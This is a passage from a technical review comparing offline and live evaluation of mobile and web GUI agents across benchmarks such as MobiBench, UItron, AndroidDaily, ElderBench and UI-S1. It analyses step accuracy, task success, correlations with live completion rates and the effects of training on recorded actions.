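Accepting only one action halved the agent's overall score, while the overall success rate measured by MobiBench was within 1.7 percentage points of the human judges' 32.3%. Im and colleagues describe this as 94.72% agreement with human evaluators, since the gap is about 5.3% of the judges' rate. That figure doesn't measure agreement on individual tasks, because two methods could produce the same overall rate while passing completely different tasks.

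The results for particular kinds of task show that some errors cancel out. MobiBench's score was too high on medium-length tasks and too low on long ones. On tasks whose screens averaged more than 40 elements, it was nearly three times the judges' score, although this group contains only 16 tasks. Even the single-path score was too high for this group.

Im and colleagues attribute the gap on crowded screens to the recorded routes, which tend to be short and direct. After every valid action, MobiBench puts the agent back on the recorded route. In a live run, the same agent might choose a longer route with more chances to fail.

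Single-path scoring can also understate differences between models. On the full MobiBench dataset, GPT-4.1 passed 42.7% of tasks and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini passed 32.7%, a gap of 10 points. When only the recorded action counted, their scores fell to 27.4% and 23.0%, and the gap shrank to about 4 points because the larger model lost more credit for valid alternatives.

GPT-4.1 passed more than twice as many tasks as the multiplication rule predicts. It chose a valid action in 81.1% of steps, and the tasks average 8.2 steps, so the rule predicts a pass rate of about 18%. Differences in task length explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that the model's errors cluster in certain tasks.

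### Graphs of screens

A graph of screens lets an agent follow its own route without a live app. *MobiFlow* (2026) builds its graphs from several recordings of each task by labeling the screens and merging those with the same label. A merged screen keeps every action that followed it in any recording. If two recordings start differently, share one screen and then diverge, the graph contains four complete routes, because either beginning can lead to either ending.

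This takes few recordings. A screen in a popular app has about 56 interactive elements on average, but only 1.7 of them matter for a given task. Posting a comment on Weibo, a Chinese social network, takes about 15 steps, and seven recordings covered every valid route. Building and checking that graph took less than ten minutes. *MobiFlow* covers 240 tasks in 20 apps.

In the dark theme example, an agent that taps the search icon would reach the search page and have to find the setting from there. A wrong tap leaves the screen unchanged or brings up a blank page or a message. The agent can notice that the tap had no useful effect and try something else, but it doesn't have to find its way back from the page that a real phone would have opened.

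The paper states that its results match human judgment more closely than AndroidWorld's do, but it gives no figure for either, so its accuracy can't be compared with MobiBench's.

*SMAN-Bench* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), previously called Mobile-Bench-v2, uses a much larger graph, based on about 3 million screens that an automated program collected by exploring 49 apps. Language models wrote instructions to fit routes through the graph, which produced more than 12,000 tasks. An agent can move around the graph up to a step limit, and it succeeds if it reaches the final page or an equivalent one. A page is equivalent if it looks similar enough or if its buttons have the same values. Searches work only with terms from a prepared list.

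A wrong tap in this graph can lead to another real page of the app, and the agent keeps a history of its own actions. The graph therefore gives credit for alternative routes but also makes the agent deal with its mistakes. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the balance between these two effects depended on the agent:

| Agent | Simple tasks, single path | Simple tasks, graph | Complex tasks, single path | Complex tasks, graph |
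|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent-v2 with GPT-4o | 13.5% | 25.5% | 17.0% | 17.5% |
| Mobile-Agent-E with Qwen-VL-Max | 32.5% | 29.5% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| AppAgent-v1 with Qwen-VL-Max | 20.5% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 9.6% |

MobileAgent-v2 compares the result of each action with the expected result, which Xu and colleagues believe helps it recover from mistakes. AppAgent-v1 did relatively well when the test supplied a correct history, but its score on simple tasks fell by more than a third when it had to rely on its own history. Single-path scoring can therefore overstate an agent's ability even on the tasks for which the path was recorded. Because both scores come from stored screens, the comparison doesn't show how close either is to a live completion rate.

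### Matching actions with mismatched reasoning

An agent's action can also match the recorded one when its written reasoning points to a different action. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps. They gave the reasoning, the screen and the history to a separate model, which predicted the action the reasoning implied, and compared this prediction with the recorded action.

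Across six models, the agent's action matched the recorded one but its reasoning did not in 2.5% to 6.2% of AndroidControl steps. These cases made up about 3% to 9% of the steps counted as correct. The opposite mismatch was more common for all six models. In 5.5% to 12.3% of steps, the reasoning pointed to the recorded action but the agent did something else, such as tapping beside the button it had correctly described.

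The first set of figures is probably too high. Dong and colleagues compared the evaluating model's verdicts with those of human annotators and found that the model was wrong in 6% to 11% of AndroidControl cases. Since the reasoning behind most matching actions is sound, the model's mistakes on these steps will mostly be false alarms, and there could be as many false alarms as real mismatches.

Dong and colleagues may be mistaken in counting an agent's reasoning as wrong in one of their paper's examples. A user wants to listen to news podcasts in the New York Times app, and the agent is on the health page. The agent reasons that it should tap the back button in the top left corner to return to the main page. It then uses the phone's "back" command, which is also the recorded action. Li and colleagues' scoring rules treat tapping the button and using the command as equal.

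Matches that come from mistaken reasoning therefore seem to inflate step accuracy by a few points at most. They could matter more in live use, where that reasoning may stay in the agent's history.

### Why scores for the same model differ

Each row below gives two step accuracies for one model under different conditions:

| Difference | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rule or element box for taps | GUI-R1-3B | 41.5% | 49.4% |
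| Without or with training on AndroidControl | OS-ATLAS, larger model | 29.8% | 71.2% |
| Without or with a separate grounding model | GPT-4o | 20.8% | 57.0% |
| With or without the steps that open an app and end the task | GUI-Owl-7B | 61.3% | 69.0% |
| Screenshot only, or screenshot with a list of elements and a summarized history | GPT-4.1 | 39.4% | 81.1% |

The first three rows come from versions of AndroidControl and the last two from MobiBench. The two OS-ATLAS scores are for high-level instructions. The lower score measures how well the model handles an unfamiliar dataset, while the higher one also reflects what the model learned from AndroidControl's apps and annotators' habits.

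GPT-4o's lower score is from Leung and colleagues' corrected test, where GPT-4o chose the right type of action in 66.3% of steps but had a grounding accuracy of zero. Yang and colleagues paired GPT-4o with UGround, a model that locates elements on the screen, and reported a score nearly three times as high. They used a different corrected version of AndroidControl, so the grounding model may not account for the whole difference.

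Steps that open an app or end the task have a modest effect on step accuracy but a large one on offline task success, because every task includes them. GUI-Owl-7B passed none of MobiBench's 508 tasks when these steps were scored and 36.2% when they were not. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, another open model for operating screens, passed 7.7% when they were scored and 32.1% when they were not.

Im and colleagues suggest that such models see too few examples of these two actions in training. A mismatch between the model's action format and the test's could have the same effect. GUI-Owl completed 55.7% of the basic tasks in *MobiFlow*, which used the model's official harness, so it can evidently finish tasks under other conditions.

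The largest unexplained difference is between two results for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on AndroidControl with high-level instructions. Dong and colleagues measured a step accuracy of 76.1% on 10,161 steps with the original labels, while Yang and colleagues measured 45.2% on 398 corrected samples. A model that had learned the dataset's errors would score lower on corrected labels, but if 20% of labels were wrong, this could explain at most 20 points of the 31-point difference. With 398 samples, chance could account for about 5 more.

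The rest probably comes from the harness or the matching rules. In Yang and colleagues' test, low-level instructions raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score by only 3 points, to 48.5%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 21 points. Since low-level instructions remove most of the planning, the small gain suggests UI-TARS-1.5-7B had trouble with the format or with locating elements in that setup.

Published scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with high-level instructions also vary, from 46.5% in Yang and colleagues' test to 52.7% and 61.4% elsewhere. A different prompt, tap rule or selection of steps could produce the 9-point gap between the last two, so a gap of this size between two models in different papers is not evidence that one is better.

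### What better answers still leave out

A longer list of valid actions doesn't show whether an agent can complete the approach it starts. In the dark theme example, MobiBench could give the agent credit for tapping the search icon and then move it to the Display page, so the agent would never have to type a search term or choose the right result. Semi-online evaluation, which keeps the agent's own earlier outputs in the history, would preserve its plan to search but still show it the recorded page.

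Recording every valid route would solve this, but it would take a lot of work. For the AndroidWorld tasks, Im and colleagues estimate that annotators would have to visit about 6,533 pages, compared with 991 for MobiBench. Merging screens reduces the work but can remove differences that matter. Two checkout pages may look almost identical even though one cart contains the wrong size of shoe. If the graph treats them as the same page, an agent that orders the wrong pair would pass.

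Even with a complete set of valid routes, a recorded test can measure little of what an agent does after an invalid action. MobiBench ends the task there, and *MobiFlow* usually keeps the agent where it was. SMAN-Bench can show the agent the page it opened by mistake, but only if the automated program that explored the app visited that page.

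## The same agents scored both ways on the same tasks

An agent's live completion rate is usually lower than its step accuracy, the share of recorded steps it matches. But it may be higher than the agent's offline task success rate, since a single mismatched step fails the whole task offline.

Few papers report all three scores for the same agents on roughly the same tasks. One exception is the paper on UItron, a family of open models from the Chinese delivery company Meituan for operating phones and computers.

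### UItron in Chinese apps

In *UItron*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had annotators record 109 tasks, comprising 545 steps, in popular Chinese apps for the offline test. None of the tasks appeared in the training data. They kept 86 of the tasks for the live test and dropped the rest because logging in automatically was risky or unreliable. The agents operated real Android phones through a server, and GPT-4o judged from the record of each run whether the agent had completed the task.

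The last column of the table applies the multiplication rule, raising each step accuracy to the fifth power because the tasks average five steps:

| Model | Step accuracy | Offline task success | Live completion rate | Multiplication rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 75.1% | 22.4% | Not reported | 24% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% | 28% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 80.5% | 32.8% | Not reported | 34% |
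| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% | 39% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% | 42% |

The rule predicts offline task success well here. Its predictions are within 2 percentage points for four models and about 5 points too low for UItron-72B, though with so few tasks that gap could be due to chance. On MobiBench, GPT-4.1 passed more than twice as many tasks as the rule predicted. Errors seem to have been spread more evenly over tasks in the Chinese apps than on MobiBench.

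The rule does less well at predicting live completion, which was 6 to 12 points higher than predicted for the three models tested live.

### Why live completion was higher than offline task success

All three models completed a larger share of tasks live than they passed offline. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to an agent's freedom on a live phone to explore, notice a mistake and return to the previous screen. In the offline test, the same mistake fails the task immediately.

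Valid alternative actions probably contributed too, but the published scores don't separate them from real mistakes that the agent corrected.

Under the multiplication rule, UI-TARS-1.5-7B would need to get 83% of steps right to complete 38.9% of five-step tasks, but it matched only 77% of recorded actions. The difference could be explained if about a quarter of its mismatches did no lasting harm. The same calculation gives about a quarter for UItron-72B and an eighth for UItron-7B. These are net estimates, since problems such as slow-loading pages would have lowered the live scores.

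### Other differences between the two tests

Some of the gap may come from differences in training rather than the method of scoring. The offline results for UItron come from a version trained only on demonstrations and other labeled examples, while the live results come from a version that also went through reinforcement learning, which may have raised its scores. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an existing model from another developer, had the largest gap, at 9.6 points, and UItron's extra training can't explain it.

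The live test left out some tasks, which could also affect the gap between the offline and live scores. UItron-72B passed nearly half of all tasks offline. If it passed only about a quarter of the omitted tasks offline, its offline success rate on the remaining tasks would equal its live completion rate. UI-TARS-1.5-7B would have to have failed practically all of the omitted tasks offline for its gap to disappear.

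The two tests also define success differently. The offline test requires every action to match exactly, while the live test relies on a judge model, which may accept a run that didn't achieve the goal. UItron-72B's 6.7-point gap amounts to about six tasks, so a slightly lenient judge could have produced it. The paper's introduction describes averaging scores from several judge models, but its account of the experiment mentions only GPT-4o.

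The offline test may have contained a few more tasks than the 109 the paper states. The five offline success rates don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 109, but they all do out of 116.

With samples this small, chance could account for a gap of 10 points if the two sets of results were independent. Per-task results would allow a more sensitive comparison because they would show how often an agent passed a task in one test and failed it in the other. All three gaps have the same sign, but this adds only a little evidence of a real difference because the models shared the same tasks and judge.

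The earlier comparison of M3A's scores on AndroidWorld tasks is stronger evidence that matching a single recording is too strict. With the agent unchanged, accepting several actions per step doubled its offline score and brought it close to the live completion rate, so most of the gap between the two came from marking valid alternative actions as wrong.

### A larger gap on the web

Agents that operate websites show the same pattern. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) tested SeeAct, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4V to describe the next action and then choose a matching page element. They scored it on 90 tasks from Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded web tasks, and then ran it on the live websites. A person watched each live run, prevented harmful actions such as placing an order, and judged whether the agent had completed the task.

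Zheng and colleagues also calculated a more lenient offline score, which allows one wrong step per task:

| Agent | Step accuracy | Offline, no errors | Offline, one error allowed | Live completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 38% | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with a person locating the elements | 63% | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, reading the page as text | 30% | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
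| FLAN-T5-XL, trained on Mind2Web | 39% to 54% | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |

The step accuracies are averages over three groups of 30 tasks, except for FLAN-T5-XL, where the range covers the three full test sets.

Sager and colleagues' survey cites scores of 12% offline and 36% live for the web agent SeeAct. The 12% matches the lenient offline score. Under the usual definition of offline task success, which allows no errors, SeeAct passed only 3 of the 90 tasks offline but completed 34 live. The gap between its offline and live results was therefore much larger than the survey suggests.

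Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the variety of ways to complete a task on a website. In one of their examples, GPT-4V proposed correcting a phone number that was in the wrong format. The comparison is better matched than UItron's because the same people selected both sets of tasks and kept them the same size. It still isn't exact, because they updated dates in tasks such as booking a flight and replaced tasks that changes to the websites had made impossible.

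FLAN-T5-XL is an exception. It did better live than under the strict offline rule, but much worse than under the lenient one. It was trained on Mind2Web's recordings and often came within one step of reproducing a whole task, yet it completed only 8 of the 90 tasks on live websites. Allowing one error offline gives an agent credit for a task it might have failed at that step.

### Step accuracy and completion rate

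UItron-72B's live completion rate was 30 points below its step accuracy but almost 7 points above its offline task success. Offline evaluation can therefore appear to greatly overstate the agent's ability or to understate it, depending on which offline measure is compared with live completion.

The gap between step accuracy and completion rate isn't by itself evidence of bias, because the first is measured per step and the second per task. Under the multiplication rule, an agent's completion rate falls as tasks get longer, even if its step accuracy is measured correctly throughout.

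An agent's completion rate doesn't have to be lower than its step accuracy. SeeAct matched 38% of recorded steps and completed 38% of live tasks. The two figures are equal by coincidence. Having to get through several steps lowered the completion rate, while alternative routes and corrected mistakes raised it. If almost all of an agent's mismatches with the recording are harmless, its completion rate can exceed its step accuracy.

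Offline task success is a better basis for judging whether offline evaluation is too strict or too lenient because, like live completion, it counts whole tasks. Offline evaluation was too strict in most of the paired results so far. The main exception is the small group of AndroidWorld tasks with crowded screens, where M3A did better offline than live even when offline scoring accepted only one action.

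### AndroidDaily

The *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese AI company StepFun, introduced the first version of AndroidDaily, a benchmark of everyday tasks, such as ordering food and hailing a ride, in popular Chinese apps. It has two separate tests. The offline test contains 3,146 recorded actions and accepts several answers for some of them, for example when two buttons lead to the same result. The live test contains 235 tasks, and a judge model determines whether the agent completed each one.

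Three models took both tests:

| Model | Accuracy on recorded actions | Live completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 67.7% | 56.6% |
| Step-GUI-4B | 87.0% | 49.1% |
| Step-GUI-8B | 89.9% | 52.5% |

Three general-purpose models took only the offline test: Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.7%, GPT-4o 17.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 10.9%.

It isn't clear whether any of the live tasks also appear among the recorded ones, so the scores can't be paired task by task. The benchmark also has no offline task success rate, so only offline step accuracy can be compared with live task completion. As in the UItron results, every model's completion rate was lower than its step accuracy. The gap was 11 points for UI-TARS-1.5 and about 38 points for each of the Step-GUI models.

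UI-TARS-1.5 had the lowest offline score of the three agents but the highest live score. The multiplication rule suggests that its offline score is misleadingly low. Under that rule, an agent with 89.9% step accuracy would complete 52.5% of tasks if they averaged about 6 steps. For UI-TARS-1.5 to complete 56.6% with 67.7% step accuracy, the same tasks would have to average about 1.5 steps, which is hardly possible for tasks such as ordering food.

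The results for each type of action point to a likely reason:

| Action type | UI-TARS-1.5 | Step-GUI-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tap | 84.4% | 88.4% |
| Type text | 73.5% | 88.3% |
| Open an app | 25.5% | 99.4% |
| Wait | 24.7% | 95.3% |
| Finish the task | 70.2% | 94.4% |

The models were 4 points apart on taps but 74 points apart on opening apps. The published percentages for opening apps are consistent with the test having 526 such actions, about a sixth of the total. If so, opening apps would account for about 12 of the 22 points between the two models' overall scores.

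UI-TARS-1.5 may have tried to open apps another way, such as tapping an icon on the home screen, which would work on a live phone but might not match the recorded command. It also scored zero on a type of action called INFO, as did GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while Step-GUI-8B scored 86.0%. Since every model from another developer scored zero, the cause is more likely an unfamiliar action format than a lack of ability. StepFun instead attributes the offline lead of its own models and UI-TARS-1.5 over the general-purpose models to better knowledge of Chinese apps.

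The live results are uncertain too. The report gives Step-GUI-8B a live score of 52.5% in its main results, but a final live score of 65.1% in its account of the model's six rounds of training. If the higher figure is correct, Step-GUI-8B leads UI-TARS-1.5 on both tests.

Live completion rates also differ widely between kinds of task, which neither a model's average live score nor its overall step accuracy can show. Step-GUI-8B completed 59.1% of the tasks that StepFun classes as atomic, the simplest kind, but only 14.0% of composite tasks, which combine several operations. UI-TARS-1.5 completed 61.4% of atomic tasks and 13.6% of composite ones.

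### Auto-UI and CogAgent on Android in the Wild

An earlier comparison used agents trained on Android in the Wild. *You Only Look at Screens* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) introduced Auto-UI, a small model that works directly from screenshots, and reported a step accuracy of 74% on the dataset. *CogAgent* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an 18-billion-parameter model of the same name, also trained partly on this dataset, which scored slightly higher. *CoCo-Agent* (2024) lists CogAgent's published score as 76.9% overall, with 65.4% on the General subset (largely questions whose answers the agent must look up) and 71.7% on Web Shopping.

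In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran both agents live on tasks from these two subsets. They used the first 96 test instructions in each, started every run from an emulator's home screen, and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judge the results. For almost all the agents they tested, the success rates based on Gemini's judgments were within 3 percentage points of those based on human judgments.

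| Agent and subset | Published step accuracy | Live completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-UI, General | 74% over all subsets | 14.6% |
| Auto-UI, Web Shopping | 74% over all subsets | 17.7% |
| CogAgent, General | 65.4% | 25.0% |
| CogAgent, Web Shopping | 71.7% | 38.5% |

These gaps of 33 to 59 points are among the largest for agents tested on the same collection of tasks, but several things differed besides the scoring method. The published accuracies cover many more recordings than the 96 instructions in the live test. The live test used the Base version of Auto-UI, which may not be the version that scored 74%. Websites had also changed since people made the recordings. Bai and colleagues found that an agent trained on live runs from early June 2024 gradually did worse even on runs from the following week, unless they kept updating it.

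The way researchers divided the dataset may have raised the published scores. Zhang and Zhang assigned recordings to training or testing at random within each subset, so recordings of the same instruction could fall on both sides. The General subset has 9,476 recordings of 545 instructions, about 17 for each. *SeeClick* (2024) instead divided the data by instruction and kept one recording of each, so that an agent couldn't do well by memorizing tasks. This overlap doesn't explain the low live scores, because both agents had also trained on the instructions Bai and colleagues used.

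The live tasks were possible to complete. Bai and colleagues trained Auto-UI further with reinforcement learning, mostly on its own live runs, and its completion rate rose to 71.9% on General and 67.2% on Web Shopping. The extra training most consistently reduced failures in which the agent made a mistake and couldn't recover. In one such run before the extra training, an agent looking for a restaurant's menu accidentally opened the voice input page and stayed there until it ran out of steps.

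The live scores are low, but higher than the multiplication rule predicts. Based on counts in Zhang and Zhang, recordings average about 9 screens in General and 13 in Web Shopping. With CogAgent's published accuracies, the rule gives completion rates of about 2% and 1%, compared with 25.0% and 38.5% in the live test. The selected instructions may have been shorter than average, and errors may have clustered in certain tasks. Web tasks also allow many routes. For example, an agent can reach a shop by typing its address or searching for its name.

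As with UItron, live completion in the older results was therefore far below step accuracy, but above the rate you would get by multiplying step accuracy across a task's steps. These results don't directly compare live completion with offline task success.

### ElderBench

The more recent *ElderBench* has a live test and an offline test, but they use different tasks, so it doesn't offer a paired comparison. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people aged 59 to 84 in China and collected 249 tasks that these people wanted help with on their phones. Many of the requests were indirect or incomplete, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." The live test has 130 of the tasks, and the offline test has the other 119.

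All nine models they tested had higher success rates live than offline, often by a wide margin:

| Model | Live completion rate, 130 tasks | Offline task success, 119 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 76.2% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 68.5% | 20.2% |
| AutoGLM | 51.5% | 20.2% |
| UI-Venus-1.5 | 50.8% | 31.1% |

The two tests share no tasks or apps. Zhan and colleagues put a task in the offline test if running it live would raise privacy concerns or give unstable results. The offline tasks come from five apps for payments, communication, ride-hailing, shopping and travel, and the live tasks come from 15 others. The two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to scoring, and Zhan and colleagues warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison.

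The offline test is also less strict than matching a single recording. It merges several people's recordings of each task into a graph and accepts any route through it, allows taps to miss by up to 50 pixels, and tolerates small differences in typed text. These features should reduce the penalty for valid alternatives, yet the gap is, surprisingly, much larger than UItron's. The graphs may still omit many valid routes, or the offline tasks may be harder.

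Running the offline tasks live would help separate these explanations, but many involve payments or private accounts. It would be easier to record screens for the 130 live tasks and score the same models on the recordings. That would give a paired comparison for nine models, three times as many as in the UItron study.

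## Whether a higher offline score predicts more completed tasks

A developer choosing between two agents may only need to know which one will complete more tasks. Offline scores can be useful for this even if they are far from the live completion rates. Suppose three agents pass 10%, 20% and 30% of tasks offline and complete 35%, 50% and 65% live. The offline scores are far too low, but they rank the agents correctly. Three other agents might pass 40%, 50% and 60% offline and complete 60%, 50% and 40% live. Their offline and live scores have the same average, but a developer who picked the agent with the highest offline score would get the one that completes the fewest tasks live.

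A correlation across agents can distinguish these cases, but paired gaps like UItron's can't. Pearson's correlation, *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and its square, R², is the share of the variation in completion rates that the line accounts for. Spearman's correlation uses only the agents' rankings on each measure. All three depend heavily on which agents are in the sample. If some can barely operate a phone and others are very good at it, almost any sensible test will correlate with completion rate.

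### The semi-online metric in UI-S1

In *UI-S1*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how well several scores predict completion rate on AndroidWorld. Step accuracy had an R² of 0.470 on AndroidControl with high-level instructions and 0.398 on GUI-Odyssey. Their own metric, Semi-Online Performance, had an R² of 0.934.

This metric uses the recorded tasks in AndroidControl's test set:

1. The agent sees the first recorded screen and proposes an action.
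2. If the action matches the recorded one, the agent sees the next recorded screen. Its history now contains its own action and reasoning.
3. At the first mismatch, the run ends.

An agent's progress on a task is the number of steps it matched before the run ended, divided by the number of steps in the recording. The final score is the average of the mean progress over all tasks and the share of tasks in which every step matched. An agent that taps the wrong tab at the second of five steps has a progress of 20%, even if it would have matched the other four steps and had a step accuracy of 80%.

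The level of this score says little about live use. UI-TARS-7B matched every step in only 14.0% of the recorded tasks but completed 33.0% of AndroidWorld's. A single valid alternative action ends the run, so the metric penalizes alternatives even more than step accuracy does. Its value lies in how it ranks agents. The table shows the nine models for which Lu and colleagues published all three scores, in order of step accuracy:

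| Model | Step accuracy, AndroidControl | Semi-online score | Completion rate, AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 72.5% | 21.1 | 33.0% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 69.2% | 13.9 | 16.4% |
| UI-S1-7B | 68.2% | 24.4 | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, semi-online reinforcement learning | 66.8% | 23.3 | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, offline reinforcement learning | 59.0% | 14.4 | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, supervised training | 56.1% | 13.2 | 21.7% |
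| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no extra training | 52.7% | 13.0 | 14.9% |
| OS-Genesis-7B | 44.4% | 5.3 | 17.4% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 29.8% | 11.5 | 12.1% |

Step accuracy most clearly misranks AgentCPM-GUI-8B. Offline, the model scored only 3 points below UI-TARS-7B and slightly above UI-S1-7B, but it completed half as many tasks as either. The semi-online score ranks it more accurately, placing it near the untrained Qwen model, which has a similar completion rate.

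Qwen2.5-VL-7B's step accuracy rose from 52.7% to 59.0% after offline reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for matching recorded actions. Its completion rate rose from 14.9% to 15.7%, or one more task out of 116. Compared with offline reinforcement learning, supervised training on the same data led to lower step accuracy but seven more completed tasks.

The semi-online score also ranks those two versions in the wrong order. It underrates a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which scored only 14.0 but completed 31.5% of tasks, about as many as the 7B model with a score of 23.3.

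### How one model changes the result

Lu and colleagues don't say which models they included in the regression that gave 0.934. Their main results include both a semi-online score and an AndroidWorld completion rate in 11 cases, and R² for those 11 is only about 0.57. Recalculating R² for the nine models in the table shows how much it depends on a single one:

| Predictor of AndroidWorld completion rate | R², nine models | R² without OS-Genesis-7B |
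|---|---|---|
| Step accuracy, AndroidControl | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Step accuracy, GUI-Odyssey | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Semi-online score | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Live completion rate, General tasks from Android in the Wild | 0.40 | 0.87 |

The semi-online score remains the best predictor in both columns, though by a smaller margin than in the published figures. For comparison, the last row shows how well one live test predicts another. The second live test predicts AndroidWorld results less well than AndroidControl does when the sample includes OS-Genesis-7B, but it does far better when that model is excluded.

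Most of the correlation between semi-online score and completion rate comes from the difference between two groups of models. UI-TARS-7B, UI-S1-7B and the other model with semi-online training did well on both tests, and the remaining six did poorly on both. Among those six, the correlation is about zero.

Lu and colleagues also trained two of the three strong models on AndroidControl recordings and kept each model's own outputs in its history, as the metric does. This close resemblance between the training and the metric may have given the two models an advantage on the metric over models trained differently.

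A larger comparison in the same paper gives the metric some further support. Lu and colleagues trained 30 versions of their 7B model, varying the amount of data and what happened after a mismatch during training. Across these versions, the semi-online score accounts for about 76% of the variation in completion rate. They didn't publish ordinary step accuracies for these versions, so it isn't clear whether the simpler score would have predicted completion as well.

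### Changing only the history

Lu and colleagues' metric differs from ordinary offline evaluation in that the agent keeps its own history and the run stops at the first mismatch. Either change could explain the better prediction. Qu and colleagues tested a method that changes only the history. Their toolkit, GUIEvalKit, still scores every step. The history contains the model's own action and reasoning for each earlier step it matched, and the recorded action for each step it missed.

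They compared both kinds of step accuracy, averaged over five recorded datasets, with completion rates on AndroidWorld:

| Model | Offline step accuracy | Semi-online step accuracy | Semi-online progress | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 56.7% | 55.9% | 8.2% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 62.8% | 9.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.7% | 8.4% | 52.0% |
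| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1% | 76.2% | 15.8% | 65.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 67.4% | 12.0% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 71.7% | 14.2% | 67.0% |
| R² with completion rate | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.54 | |
| Spearman correlation with completion rate | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.77 | |

Semi-online step accuracy predicted completion somewhat better than offline step accuracy, but the evidence is weak. With only six models, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of these correlations does.

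The advantage of semi-online evaluation also depends entirely on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Offline evaluation ranks this model above Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, which completed four times as many tasks, while semi-online evaluation ranks it below. Without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, both methods rank the other five models in the same order, and R² is slightly higher for offline step accuracy (0.67) than for semi-online step accuracy (0.65).

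Even that reversal is uncertain. The paper gives Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking a semi-online step accuracy of 57.7% in the data for this comparison but 54.8% in its main results. If the lower figure is correct, the two models stay in the wrong order. Spearman's correlation then falls to 0.66, the same as for offline evaluation, and R² falls to 0.54.

The top three completion rates are within 1.1 points of each other, or about one task. UI-Venus-Navi-72B had the highest step accuracy under both methods but the third-highest completion rate, so a single task could have made a correct ranking by step accuracy appear incorrect.

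The history seems to have a modest effect on step accuracy. In eight models, the semi-online method raised the average by 0.1 to 3.7 points. When Qu and colleagues drew more of GUI-Owl-7B's history from its own earlier outputs, its step accuracy rose, and recent steps mattered more than early ones. An effect of this size could reorder models with similar scores, but it is too small to explain why AgentCPM-GUI-8B completed half as many tasks as UI-TARS-7B. Much of the success of Lu and colleagues' metric may therefore come from stopping at the first mismatch. Qu and colleagues describe their own method as an approximation that can't replace live evaluation.

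### Checkpoints from the same training runs

Developers also use offline scores to choose among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. For the GUI-Libra models, Yang and colleagues measured step accuracy on AndroidControl and completion rate on AndroidWorld for every checkpoint from their 3B and 7B training runs. Only some of these runs included a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

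| Checkpoints | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | Not reported |
| With the penalty | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Without the penalty | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Step accuracy accounted for about 79% of the variation in completion rate (R²) with the penalty and 40% without it. The published significance levels imply about 14 checkpoints in each group. With samples this small, a difference between correlations of 0.89 and 0.63 could arise by chance roughly one time in ten. This calculation also treats the checkpoints as independent, although successive versions of one model have much in common.

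In the runs without the penalty, the reward for matching recorded actions kept rising while step accuracy on the test set and completion rate on AndroidWorld both fell. The models' choices also became less varied. In a separate comparison of 3B models, a small penalty gave a step accuracy of 55.8% and a completion rate of 25.2%, compared with 49.8% and 21.7% without one. A penalty 50 times as large lowered the completion rate to 20.0%, so keeping a model very close to its starting point can also reduce task completion.

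### Why optimizing the score weakens it

An agent can raise its offline score by copying the annotators' habits more closely, without making fewer mistakes, as Yang and colleagues' example with two agents showed. Before anyone trains on the score, models' scores differ mostly because of general abilities, such as reading screens and understanding instructions, which help in both kinds of test. Training directly on recorded actions also makes models differ in how well they imitate the annotators. Better imitation raises the offline score but doesn't necessarily help a model complete live tasks, so models with the same score may now differ in ability. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

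The UI-S1 results fit this account. After offline reinforcement learning on recordings from AndroidControl, the model's step accuracy rose by 6 points on that benchmark but fell from 52.4% to 48.7% on GUI-Odyssey. Its completion rate on live web tasks from Android in the Wild fell from 28.8% to 19.8%.

Besides the penalty for moving away from the starting model, Yang and colleagues tried penalizing mismatches less on screens that may have several good actions. The model proposes eight actions for each screen, and if few of them match the recording, training reduces the penalty for the rest. In their 4B model, this raised completion on AndroidWorld from 39.1% to 42.6%, about four tasks, and step accuracy on AndroidControl from 59.8% to 62.3%. With low-level instructions, step accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

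### Seventeen agents under one procedure

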